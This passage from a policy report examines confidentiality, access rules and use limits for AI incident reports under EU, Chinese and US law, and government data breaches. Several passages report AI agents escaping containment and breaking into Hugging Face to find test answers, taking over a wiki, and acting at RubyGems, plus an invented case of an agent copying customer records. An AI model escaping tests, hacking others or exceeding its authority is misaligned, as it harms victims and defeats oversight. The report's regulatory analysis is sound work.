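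An incident report could contain both kinds of information. A description of a flaw that can still be exploited would fall under public security, and no public-interest argument could make it public. By contrast, if the developer said that publishing the date it noticed the attack would hurt its business, a requester could reply that other companies need to know how long such attacks go unnoticed. This is close to the grading in the gateway case.

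The override is hard to use, though. In *LPN and Finland v Commission* (2013), the Court of Justice held that general appeals to transparency are not enough. A requester therefore has to show why disclosure matters in the particular case, which is difficult without having seen the document.

The courts also let the Commission presume that whole classes of documents, including its cartel and merger files, are confidential without assessing each one. The Commission could ask for the same treatment for investigations under the AI Act. But in *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice held that the EU's medicines regulator did not have to apply that presumption to clinical study reports. It let the regulator release most of a report that the manufacturer wanted to keep secret, because the company had not shown specifically how disclosure would harm it. This is probably the better precedent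 for someone who requests a Model Report, because AI test results are more like a clinical study than a cartel file.

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, tested the access rules on an AI system when he asked an EU research agency for documents about iBorderCtrl, a publicly funded trial of software meant to detect lies from travellers' faces. In 2021 the General Court, the EU's lower court, found that the agency should have released some general material about the law and ethics of such technology, but could withhold most information about the system itself to protect its developers' commercial interests. The Court of Justice rejected Breyer's appeal in 2023.

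### The closed section for police and border systems

The Act's database of high-risk systems is mostly public. A provider of software that ranks job applicants, for example, must enter its name, the system's purpose, a short account of the data the system uses and how it works, and the countries where it is available. A public body that uses a high-risk system must also register that use.

The European register puts biometric, law enforcement, migration, asylum and border systems in a "secure non-public section" if police or border authorities use them for those purposes. The public cannot see any part of these entries. The entries also omit several fields, because the European Union (2024) permits only a listed set in this section.

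| Information | Ordinary high-risk system | Police, migration or border system |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, name and purpose of the system | Public | Closed section |
| Whether it is in use, and in which countries | Public | Closed section |
| Data it uses and how it works | Public | Not in the database |
| Certificate from an outside body, if any | Public | Not in the database |
| Instructions for use | Public | Not in the database |
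| Reasons for claiming that the system is not high-risk | Public | Not in the database |
| Summary of a public body's fundamental rights assessment | Public | Not in the database |

The second-to-last row concerns systems that their providers have concluded are not really high-risk. The Act allows this conclusion when, for example, a system performs only a narrow procedural task. Most providers must still register the system and publish their reasons. If a provider of police software reaches the same conclusion, it does not have to enter its reasons, even in the closed section.

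Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these uses, usually data protection regulators, can read the closed section. If a police or immigration authority has built the system itself, it keeps the technical documentation on its premises. The regulator can see it immediately or obtain a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it.

Civil liberties groups, including EDRi and Access Now, objected to the secrecy while the EU was negotiating the Act. The public can see the least about AI systems where the state has the most power over people. An unfair risk score at a border can contribute to someone's detention or deportation, but neither that person nor their lawyer can check whether the system exists, whereas job applicants can look up a hiring program that may unfairly reject them.

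Defenders of the closed section reply that smugglers and other criminals would study an open register to learn which tools to evade. They add that independent regulators can read the entries, demand the full documentation and act for people who cannot. The risk of evasion is a good reason to hide how a border system weighs a traveller's route or documents, but a weak one for hiding that a country scores travellers at all, since a smuggler can't do much with that fact alone.

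The reply also does not explain why the closed entries contain so little. Criminals could not read them, so leaving fields out does not make it harder for criminals to evade the police. The omissions limit the damage if someone steals the database, but they also leave a regulator with too little information to notice a problem without asking for the documentation. A better arrangement would put the details in the closed section and publish yearly counts of systems by country and broad purpose. If a category had only one or two systems, officials could combine it with another.

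### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) identifies the postponement of many high-risk duties as the most significant change. The duties for stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027. The closed section will therefore hold little until then, and regulators cannot yet show whether it works as its defenders promise.

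The Commission had also wanted to ease registration for providers that judge their own systems not to be high-risk, according to a summary of the proposal published by IPEX, an information exchange between Europe's parliaments. These providers' register entries are the easiest way for an outsider to find one that has wrongly exempted itself. The same proposal would give the AI Office oversight of many systems that companies build on general-purpose models, so it would receive records on both the models and the systems.

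The more immediate change came on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also impose fines for incomplete answers. The Next Web reported that the enforcing unit had 36 people. Before the powers began, The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that the office preferred to start with informal technical discussions and use its formal powers if those failed.

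OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face came just before that date. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins of its own, both told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them. OpenAI says it announced the attack a day after discovering its part in it, so the Commission must have heard within about a day of that discovery. California officials later decided that their law did not require the attack to be reported.

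Commentators disagree about whether EU law required a report. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one it had never released. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) concludes that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the rules cover this attack but warns that they may not cover future ones. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test. The Act does not settle the point, though it would be odd if a developer had fewer duties because its agents reached the real world by accident.

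The Commission's handling of OpenAI's other incidents is harder to follow. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages there. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote in September that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that the Commission received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. On 18 September Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed a report on Hugging Face, but not on the wiki or its agents' activity at RubyGems, a software registry. The Commission confirmed that it had no formal report on RubyGems.

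The two accounts of the wiki can both be right only if OpenAI filed a report that Euractiv missed. A public log with the developer's name, the date of the report and a one-line description would have resolved this without revealing anything about how the agents worked. Without such a log, outsiders can't count the reports that the AI Office has received from OpenAI.

In October the AI Office began to use its new powers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, that officials found them insufficient, and that the office then sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that developers of the most advanced models had received requests but did not name them. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the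 use of their models. A company that had left something out of its voluntary documents now risked a fine.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission had to ask for the number, so its incident reports evidently don't give it a reliable total. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argue that the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results.

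### China's filings

China started its register in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, news and products people see online. Companies must file an algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Later rules extended the duty to synthetic media and, from August 2023, to generative AI.

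In each filing, the company proposes a short text for publication and submits a much longer self-assessment to the regulator. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022), by Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment, examined the first 30 public entries and the regulator's filing instructions. The public entries gave only general descriptions of what each algorithm did. The regulator asked companies for much more, including the sources of their training data, whether they used biometric or other personal information, and how they managed security risks. Sheehan and Du could not see the companies' answers.

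Generative AI services that the public can use go through a stricter procedure. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 shows what their self-assessments have to cover:

- Reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. On a random sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
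- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer.

The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", so the closed record partly shows how well a company censors its model. A high score would be little evidence of whether the model could escape from a test environment.

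For these services, the public list gives little more than the name, company, province and filing date. The regulator had listed 302 services by the end of 2024. Analysts can see from the list which companies have entered the market, where they are and how fast the number of approved services is growing. Customers can check whether a service has completed its filing, as they could with the registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed.

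The list contains only approved services. Without the number of applications, nobody outside the regulator can calculate how many it rejected or tell whether its review is demanding or routine. The list also doesn't distinguish a model that barely reached 90% on the test questions from one that reached 99%. The regulator could publish the number of applications and the range of scores each year without naming any companies or revealing any test questions.

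## Who in government may see the records and what they may use them for

Exemptions from public-records laws keep confidential records from people outside government, but developers also have reason to worry about the officials who can see them. An official could take a developer's training methods to a new job at a rival, or give a frank incident report to a prosecutor. The California and New York laws each address the risk to training methods in about a sentence, and neither limits how officials may use incident reports. In 2022, Congress wrote much more detailed rules for cyberattack reports, although the requirement to file those reports has not yet taken effect.

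### Access inside the agency

California's Office of Emergency Services must take "all necessary precautions" to ensure that only staff with a specific need to know can read reports about internal use of frontier models, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. New York's version, on the New York State Senate's website, requires "all reasonable precautions" and allows access to anyone "authorized to know". This test is looser because New York's office could authorise a whole division without asking what each member needs. Neither section mentions named roles, security clearances, access logs or conflicts of interest, so the agencies must settle these themselves or rely on general state rules.

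An agency could start by listing the tasks a report creates. In the invented gateway case, very few people would need the whole file.

| Role | What the person needs to see | What the person can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Records custodian | Who has access and why | The contents of the report |
| Case officer | The whole report | Unrelated reports from other developers |
| Security engineer | The gateway's version and the description of the flaw | The developer's name and the agent's instructions |
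| Lawyer | The dates and the reasons the incident was reportable | The details of the flaw |
| Statistician | Type of event, time to discovery, number of records copied | The narrative and the model's identity |
| Liaison with other agencies | The extract approved for transfer | The rest of the file |

Someone also has to read the records of many cases, or nobody will notice that three developers' systems have the same flaw. That person can do the most damage, so the agency should monitor their access most closely.

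A security clearance means that the government has investigated a person and trusts them with classified information. Under the federal rules, that person must still sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know before opening a particular classified document. Most incident reports will probably be unclassified, but a state office that wanted to compare them with the National Security Agency's secret test results would need some cleared staff.

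An access log records who opened a file, when, and whether they copied it. It might show that an official opened 40 files in the week before resigning, but only if someone outside the official's team reads it. The 2022 cyber law requires logs indirectly. Reports must be stored on systems that meet the federal standard for "moderate impact" information, and NIST's controls for those systems include keeping and reviewing logs.

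Federal criminal law bars officials from taking part in a specific matter that would affect their own finances, or those of a company they are negotiating with for a job. Insider-trading law also covers officials. That law will matter more as AI developers sell shares to the public, because an unpublished report of a serious failure could move a company's share price.

The rules on leaving government are weaker. Former federal officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they personally handled, and senior ones generally may not lobby their old agency for a year. California and New York have similar restrictions. These rules limit a former official's influence over the agency, but they don't stop an engineer from leaving government and immediately joining a developer's research team.

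The agency can reduce this risk by cutting off an official's access as soon as job talks begin, and by requiring a nondisclosure agreement that continues after the official leaves. The log would show which rivals' files the official had read. A compulsory waiting period would be safer, but it would probably need legislation in California, which generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from taking a job. It would also deter some of the engineers the agency most needs.

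### Passing reports to other public bodies

Both states let the receiving office send reports elsewhere, on different terms.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What can travel | Incident reports and employees' warnings | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk |
| Who can send it | Office of Emergency Services or attorney general | The office in the Department of Financial Services |
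| Who can receive it | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Any other governmental entity |
| Attorney general | Can send reports; no rule on receiving them | The office must consider sending reports |
| Risks to trade secrets and security | The sender must "strongly consider" them | The office may consider them |
| Records law after transfer | Not mentioned | Still exempt under New York's own law |

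California's clause leaves out the internal-use summaries, so the office has no express power to send them to a federal agency, even one that could judge whether the risk is real. New York's office can send its summaries to any governmental entity, a phrase broad enough to include another state's regulator and perhaps a foreign one.

The attorney general's role matters most to developers. California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 doesn't stop the Office of Emergency Services from giving the attorney general an incident report, or the attorney general from using it in court. In New York, the office must at least consider giving such reports to the attorney general. In both states, a company's lawyers should therefore assume that the attorney general will read whatever the company files.

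Neither clause requires the sender to remove sensitive passages, obtain a written promise from the recipient or tell the developer. An official could fulfill California's duty to "strongly consider" the risks and still send everything.

California's Public Records Act does not apply to the Legislature, which has its own open-records law. That law exempts records that other state laws protect, so SB 53's exemption probably covers a legislative committee's copy of a report, but the Act does not state this.

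### Why a state exemption may not bind a federal agency

A report can lose its confidentiality under state law when it reaches a federal agency. FOIA covers records that a federal agency has obtained and controls, regardless of who wrote them. FOIA's Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold records under other secrecy laws, but only those passed by Congress. A federal official therefore cannot refuse a FOIA request by citing SB 53 or New York's law.

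The official would have to find another exemption, and in the gateway case there might not be one that covers the two days the developer took to notice the escape.

Congress, by contrast, can bind the states. Under the 2015 cybersecurity law, a state must keep a threat indicator out of its public-records system and may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activity, according to the text on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site. A state cannot impose matching conditions on Washington by statute, so it has to negotiate them. An agreement with a federal recipient should cover at least these points:

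- The state keeps control of the report, and the recipient returns or deletes its copy.
- The recipient repeats any assurance of privacy that the developer received, which strengthens a claim under Exemption 4.
- The recipient uses the report only for listed purposes, and the agreement states whether enforcement staff may read it.
- The recipient does not pass the report on without the state's consent.
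- The recipient promptly tells the state and the developer about any records request, subpoena or leak.
- The recipient logs access and lets the state inspect the log.

The first point could keep the report outside FOIA, because a document that a federal agency has only borrowed may not count as its record. But courts look at what the agency did, and an agency that has copied the report into its own files and acted on it will have difficulty arguing that the report was only a loan. No agreement can override FOIA. For the most sensitive passages, the state would do better to send an extract or let the federal official read the original at the state's office.

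Federal agencies already make agreements of this sort with one another. PolicyRisk's *Title 6 Domestic Security* shows that the 2022 cyber law lets one report satisfy two agencies if they have a documented agreement ensuring that the second agency receives the report on time. If the first agency has stricter confidentiality rules, the second must follow them. States could ask for the same confidentiality term.

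### The 2022 law on cyberattack reports

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is the most developed American example of a use limit. Congress passed it after attacks on the software company SolarWinds and the Colonial Pipeline fuel network showed that voluntary reporting was weak. Companies that run critical infrastructure will have to report a serious cyberattack to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

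CISA must then share each report with the appropriate federal agencies within another 24 hours, according to the text on govinfo. Some of those agencies may regulate the company that filed it. The law's limits therefore continue to apply to the information after CISA shares it.

govinfo's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* gives the five purposes for which federal agencies may use a report. They may use it for cybersecurity, to identify a threat or flaw, to deal with a specific threat of death, injury or serious economic harm, to protect children, and to investigate or prosecute crimes arising from the incident, along with certain other listed offences. The law also gives the company five protections.

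| Protection | What it does | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory use | No federal, state, local or tribal government may regulate or penalise the company using information that came solely from its report to CISA | A regulator can use facts from another source, or the report itself if it expressly accepts CISA reports in place of its own |
| Public records | FOIA and state and local records laws do not reach the report | CISA can still publish anonymised findings |
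| Privilege | The company can include legal advice or trade secrets without giving up their legal protection | Material that had no protection before gains none |
| Liability | Nobody can sue the company for submitting a required report | People harmed by the attack can still sue over the attack |
| Evidence | No court or regulator may use the report, or drafts made only to prepare it, in a proceeding | Logs, emails and other documents that the company made for other reasons remain available |

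Suppose a similar law covered the developer in the gateway case. A privacy regulator that learned about the 1,200 copied customer records only from the developer's report could not fine the developer for the breach. If the parts supplier complained separately, the regulator could act on the complaint. The supplier's customers could also sue. They could not use the developer's report as evidence, but they could demand the server logs from 3 to 5 March, which existed before work on the report began.

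So the law protects what a company writes for CISA, but not the underlying facts if someone can find them another way. The word "solely" could still lead to disputes. A regulator might read a report, realise where to look and then request the same facts from the company, which would argue that the investigation came from the report. An access log could settle the dispute by showing whether the regulator's investigators had opened the report before they began.

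A company that hides an attack loses most of this protection. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it first asks the company for information, and an answer at that stage still gets the usual protections. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena. According to govinfo, the director may give the subpoenaed information to the attorney general or a federal regulator, who may use it to prosecute or penalise the company. This gives companies a reason to report even attacks they expect CISA to discover anyway.

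CIRCIA also requires much more frequent public summaries than the state AI laws. CISA must publish quarterly reports with anonymised and aggregated findings, and a yearly count of its information requests and subpoenas. Congress will get monthly briefings with the numbers of compulsory and voluntary reports and a summary of the known uses of the information. Legislators can use that summary to ask whether agencies are keeping to the permitted purposes. California requires no account of how officials have used its incident reports.

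### Why the cyber law is still waiting for its final rule

The compulsory duties do not begin until the date set in CISA's final rule. In *CIRCIA*, Jaikaran (2024) expected a final rule in 2025 that would take effect in 2026. CISA published its proposal in spring 2024 but missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security.

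CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The text is not public. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that companies had objected to the proposal's scope, deadlines and overlap with other reporting duties, and that nobody outside government knows how much CISA has changed it.

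For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, but other organisations can report voluntarily. CIRCIA's rules on use, public records and evidence also cover voluntary reports of cyber incidents. As worded, CIRCIA delays only the compulsory duties until the final rule, so an AI developer might already be able to claim these protections. Mascellino also mentions an older federal programme that can protect voluntary submissions about critical infrastructure from disclosure.

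CIRCIA would still fit many AI incidents poorly, because the company that must report is the one that "experiences" the attack. In July 2026, that was Hugging Face. OpenAI was the source of the attack on Hugging Face, though it also had security failures of its own to describe. Anthropic's unwanted visa applications might not count as a cyber incident.

### For and against safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequence if it meets certain conditions, such as reporting on time. CIRCIA's version mainly restricts how others can use the report. A broader safe harbour would cancel the penalty for the underlying conduct.

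Supporters of safe harbours argue that companies report more candidly under them. The company that writes a report bears the legal risk, while most of the benefit goes to other companies that can repair the same flaw. The reporting company is often the only one that knows what happened. An agency that would never have heard about an incident without the report gives up little by promising not to punish the company for it, and may learn about a fault in time to warn others.

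The main objection is that a safe harbour can protect wrongdoing. A developer might know that its test environment leaks, keep using it because repairs would delay a product, and promptly report each escape. Full immunity would let it continue without penalty as long as it kept reporting. A company that expected an investigation could also report first, so that regulators would have to prove where they had learned every fact.

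This objection is stronger for AI developers than for the companies that CIRCIA covers. A power company that suffers a cyberattack is mainly a victim, even if its security was poor. A developer whose agents break into another company may have caused the harm to that company, so immunity for the developer could come at the victim's expense.

Conditions on the protection can answer much of the objection. A law could exclude late or false reports, deliberate or reckless conduct, and repeated failures that the developer had not tried to fix, and it could let victims claim compensation. But every condition makes the protection less certain. A lawyer who cannot predict whether officials will later call a decision reckless will advise the client to write less. A limit on the use of the report, like CIRCIA's, therefore seems a better starting point than immunity for the conduct. The writer would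 know fairly clearly how the report could be used, and a regulator could still pursue misconduct with other evidence.

### The FTC's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took the opposite approach on 14 October 2026, when it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas that an agency uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. It enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can compare what a company told customers with what the company's own files show.

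Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its share offering to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives.

Subpoenas can produce evidence that a short incident form would miss, including original emails and logs. But they arrive late, and an agency has to know enough to choose whom to subpoena. OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed more containment failures than most of their competitors, so another developer could reasonably conclude that disclosure attracts subpoenas.

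The FTC's powers also show why a limit on use has to be separate from confidentiality. When the FTC compels a company to produce documents in an investigation of this kind, federal law requires it to appoint a custodian for them, exempts them from FOIA and generally restricts access to authorised staff, though Congress and other law enforcement agencies can obtain them under certain conditions. These access rules are more specific than those in the state AI laws. But the FTC can use the documents against the company that supplied them, since that is why it asked for them. It could also demand a developer's own copy of a report to California, because SB 53's exemption only blocks public-records requests.

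Andrew Ferguson now has a role in both punishment and voluntary reporting. Curi and colleagues report that he chairs the FTC and is one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. This White House task force, which is setting up the federal reporting system, first met on 15 October, the day after the FTC sent its subpoenas. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, and its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

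In November the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This was a marked change from October, when it told companies to cooperate fully with law enforcement. But the task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its advice cannot bind a state attorney general or stop a private lawsuit, and a federal agency that follows it this year could stop next year.

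Emil Michael, who is designing the reporting system, could still separate the two roles without new legislation. He could deny FTC staff access to the system and keep a log to prove it, and Ferguson could stay out of decisions about individual reports. Developers would still lack CIRCIA's protection in court, but they would have some reason to believe that their warnings would not go straight to the agency investigating them.

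### A developer's remedies

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets and certain other confidential business information that they learned in their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. Offenders can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their jobs. The Act does not cover state officials, and it may not cover people who have already left government. A former official who took a developer's secrets to a rival could be prosecuted under the general law against stealing trade secrets.

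A developer cannot enforce the Trade Secrets Act directly, but it can sometimes use the Act to stop a planned release. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler had given the government information about its employment of women and minorities, as required of government contractors. An outsider requested the files under FOIA, the agency decided to release them, and Chrysler sued.

The Supreme Court held that neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act gave Chrysler a right to sue to keep a document secret. FOIA doesn't because its exemptions allow an agency to withhold a document but do not require it to. A company can instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that break the law, including a decision to release a document in violation of the Trade Secrets Act. Lawyers call this a reverse-FOIA suit.

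Federal agencies must generally notify a company before releasing information it has marked as commercially confidential, and give it time to object. If the company sues to stop the release, the court usually reviews the agency's decision using only the material the agency had when it decided. When submitting records, a developer should therefore mark sensitive passages and explain the likely harm from releasing them, because it may be too late to add the explanation during a lawsuit.

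SB 53 leaves a gap similar to the one in *Chrysler*, because an exemption from a public-records law normally allows an agency to withhold records but doesn't require it to. The ban on including trade secrets in the annual report is stronger, because the office has no choice about leaving them out.

A court order can't make information secret again once it has been published, so a company may have to settle for money. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) sets out when the federal government has to pay. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register pesticides. Congress later let the agency publish some of this data and use it to assess rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, and that the Constitution may require compensation if the government takes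 it. The result depended on what protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each set of data.

| Date of submission | What the law then promised | Compensation for later disclosure or use |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No specific promise of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not disclose data marked as trade secrets, or use it for a rival's application without permission | Yes, if the EPA broke the promise and destroyed the data's value |
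| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could publish safety data, and use a company's data for rivals after a set period | No, if the EPA followed those rules |

The Court held that the Trade Secrets Act, a general criminal law, did not promise secrecy for Monsanto's earliest data. In the middle period, Monsanto had a specific promise it could reasonably rely on when it submitted data. From October 1978, it knew the terms and chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell its products.

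The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer's trade secrets. SB 53 expressly allows officials to send incident reports to the Legislature and the federal government, so a developer would have little basis for claiming compensation if they did. The claim would be much stronger if California published a trade secret in its annual report, because the Act forbids that. If California repealed its confidentiality rules in 2028, a developer would have a better claim for reports it filed in 2026 than for those it filed after the repeal.

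Companies that report to the federal task force currently have less assurance of confidentiality, because it has not promised to keep their reports secret. A developer will be in a better position if it asks for a written confidentiality agreement before reporting rather than afterwards, provided the official who signs has the authority to make that promise.

Warning companies that their records may be disclosed may not always protect the government from a claim that it took their trade secrets. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and announced that it might publish the lists. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court held that this would take the companies' trade secrets without compensation, even though they had been warned. A state that required companies to disclose a model's full training recipe in order to do business there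 could face the same argument.

*Monsanto* would not help a developer whose complaint was embarrassment. The developer in the gateway case took two days to notice the escape. That delay is not a trade secret, so the developer would have no property claim if an agency broke a promise of confidentiality and published it. To keep its own account of the delay out of a regulator's case, the developer would need a use limit that was in force when it filed the report.

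## Protecting the records from theft

A use limit can stop a regulator from using a developer's report against that developer, but it has no effect on someone who steals the report. Since 2014, hackers have broken into several US government systems that held confidential submissions, most recently in November 2026.

### Who would want them

Foreign intelligence services have the widest interest in AI records. System specifications would help a rival country's laboratories catch up, and descriptions of safeguards and unrepaired flaws would help its hackers. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), the transcript of a California hearing on 10 August, gives an example of their methods. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told legislators that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's model to spy on 30 organisations, including government agencies,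 and that the model had done 80 to 90% of the work.

Criminals would look for flaws to exploit and secrets to hold for ransom. They could also sell a developer's shares before news of a serious failure came out. A competitor would mainly want training methods. An established company probably wouldn't risk a break-in, but it might hire someone who had already taken the files. Insiders don't need to break in, so an agency's internal access rules matter as much as its firewalls.

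AI agents may belong on this list too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, and a government office that keeps secret benchmark tasks holds such answers too.

A thief who breaks into one developer's systems can learn more about that developer than any agency knows, and might take the model weights. A central store of government records has less detail, but it covers every developer and sorts their weaknesses under the same headings. A thief who broke into it could see which safeguard had failed at three companies and then attack the one that had not yet replaced it.

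### Four break-ins at federal agencies

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) kept the background investigations for federal security clearances. Applicants must disclose debts, drug use and foreign contacts, so a foreign intelligence service could use the files to choose whom to blackmail or recruit. In March 2014 OPM learned that a hacker was in its network. It watched the intruder until late May, then shut them out because they were getting close to the background files. But according to SecurityWeek, a second hacker had entered on 7 May with credentials stolen from a contractor, and stayed undetected for nearly a year. Tom's Hardware's *House Oversight Committee Blames Former OPM Leadership* reports that the theft exposed files on 21.5 million people, as well as 5.6 million fingerprints, which nobody can change.

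The House Oversight Committee's staff report *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) found that OPM could have prevented the breach and that its leaders had ignored repeated advice from the agency's inspector general. Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model* quotes the report's criticism that OPM had not adopted strong multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The committee's Democrats put more of the blame on contractors. CyberScoop reported that one contractor, KeyPoint, had stored OPM credentials improperly. Both sides may be right, since a stolen password would have been much less useful if OPM had also required a physical token. The staff report recommended using Social Security numbers less and adopting "zero trust", which means checking every request even if it comes from inside the network. In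 2019 the government moved background investigations to the Defense Department.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs EDGAR, the system through which companies file their financial reports. Companies can send a test file to check that EDGAR will accept the real one, and some put their actual unpublished earnings in the test. The SEC (2019) alleges that a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, got around the login controls in 2016 and copied these files. Traders used them to buy and sell shares before at least 157 earnings announcements, making at least $4.1 million. Ieremenko had previously hacked newswire services, which hold many companies' press releases before publication, and EDGAR held even more of the same kind of information.

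SEC staff repaired the flaw in October 2016 after detecting an attack, but attempts to get back in continued until early 2017, according to SEC Actions. Staff did not discover the trading until August 2017, the ABA Banking Journal reported. The SEC's chairman first learned of the intrusion that month, and the public learned of it in September. Companies could have avoided most of the damage by putting invented figures in their test files. In *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action*, Clayton (2019) describes the wide security review that followed the intrusion and concedes that "No system can be entirely safe from a cyber intrusion." Clayton now leads the White House task force that is setting up federal AI incident reporting.

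CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, held records more like those that would describe an AI developer's safeguards. Chemical plants used its Chemical Security Assessment Tool to report which dangerous substances they had, how they stored them, and what fences, locks, alarms and cyber controls protected them. They also submitted the names and birth dates of people whom the government would check for terrorist ties. In January 2024 an intruder installed a web shell, a hidden program for running commands, on an Ivanti device that provided remote access to the tool. Days earlier, CISA had issued an emergency directive telling other agencies to deal with flaws in the same product.

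CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* says that investigators found no sign that the intruder got past the device or took any data. CISA had encrypted all the information, and the intruder could not reach the keys. The agency took the tool offline as soon as it noticed the activity but did not write to the plants until 20 June, almost five months later (CISA, 2024). Officials had been confirming the breach to reporters since March, according to TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*. CISA could not write to the people whose names the plants had submitted, because it had never collected their addresses, so it asked the plants to tell them. Collecting less data made it harder to notify people, but that is a small drawback compared with losing 21.5 million complete files.

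The most recent case is the closest to AI incident reporting. Banks must send confidential reports of suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). *FinCEN hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that automated filings began to fail on 18 November 2026. Six days later, FinCEN announced that someone had gained access to "a limited subset of its systems" and that it had taken some of them offline. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators had found no evidence of a breach of the main databases. FinCEN has not said whether the intrusion caused the filing failures.

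Markovic (2026) explains in *US agency tracking money laundering is latest casualty* that FinCEN gave affected filers until 30 December to submit reports due from 18 November onwards. FinCEN told banks to call a hotline if they needed to get a suspicious activity report to law enforcement. An AI agency could not wait six weeks for a warning that the law requires within 24 hours, so it would need a backup like the hotline that did not depend on its portal.

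The intruders got into both EDGAR and the chemical tool at the point where outsiders connect. California's incident-reporting portal must also be reachable from the internet. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services called the portal secure but did not describe its protections.

### How AI changes the speed of an attack

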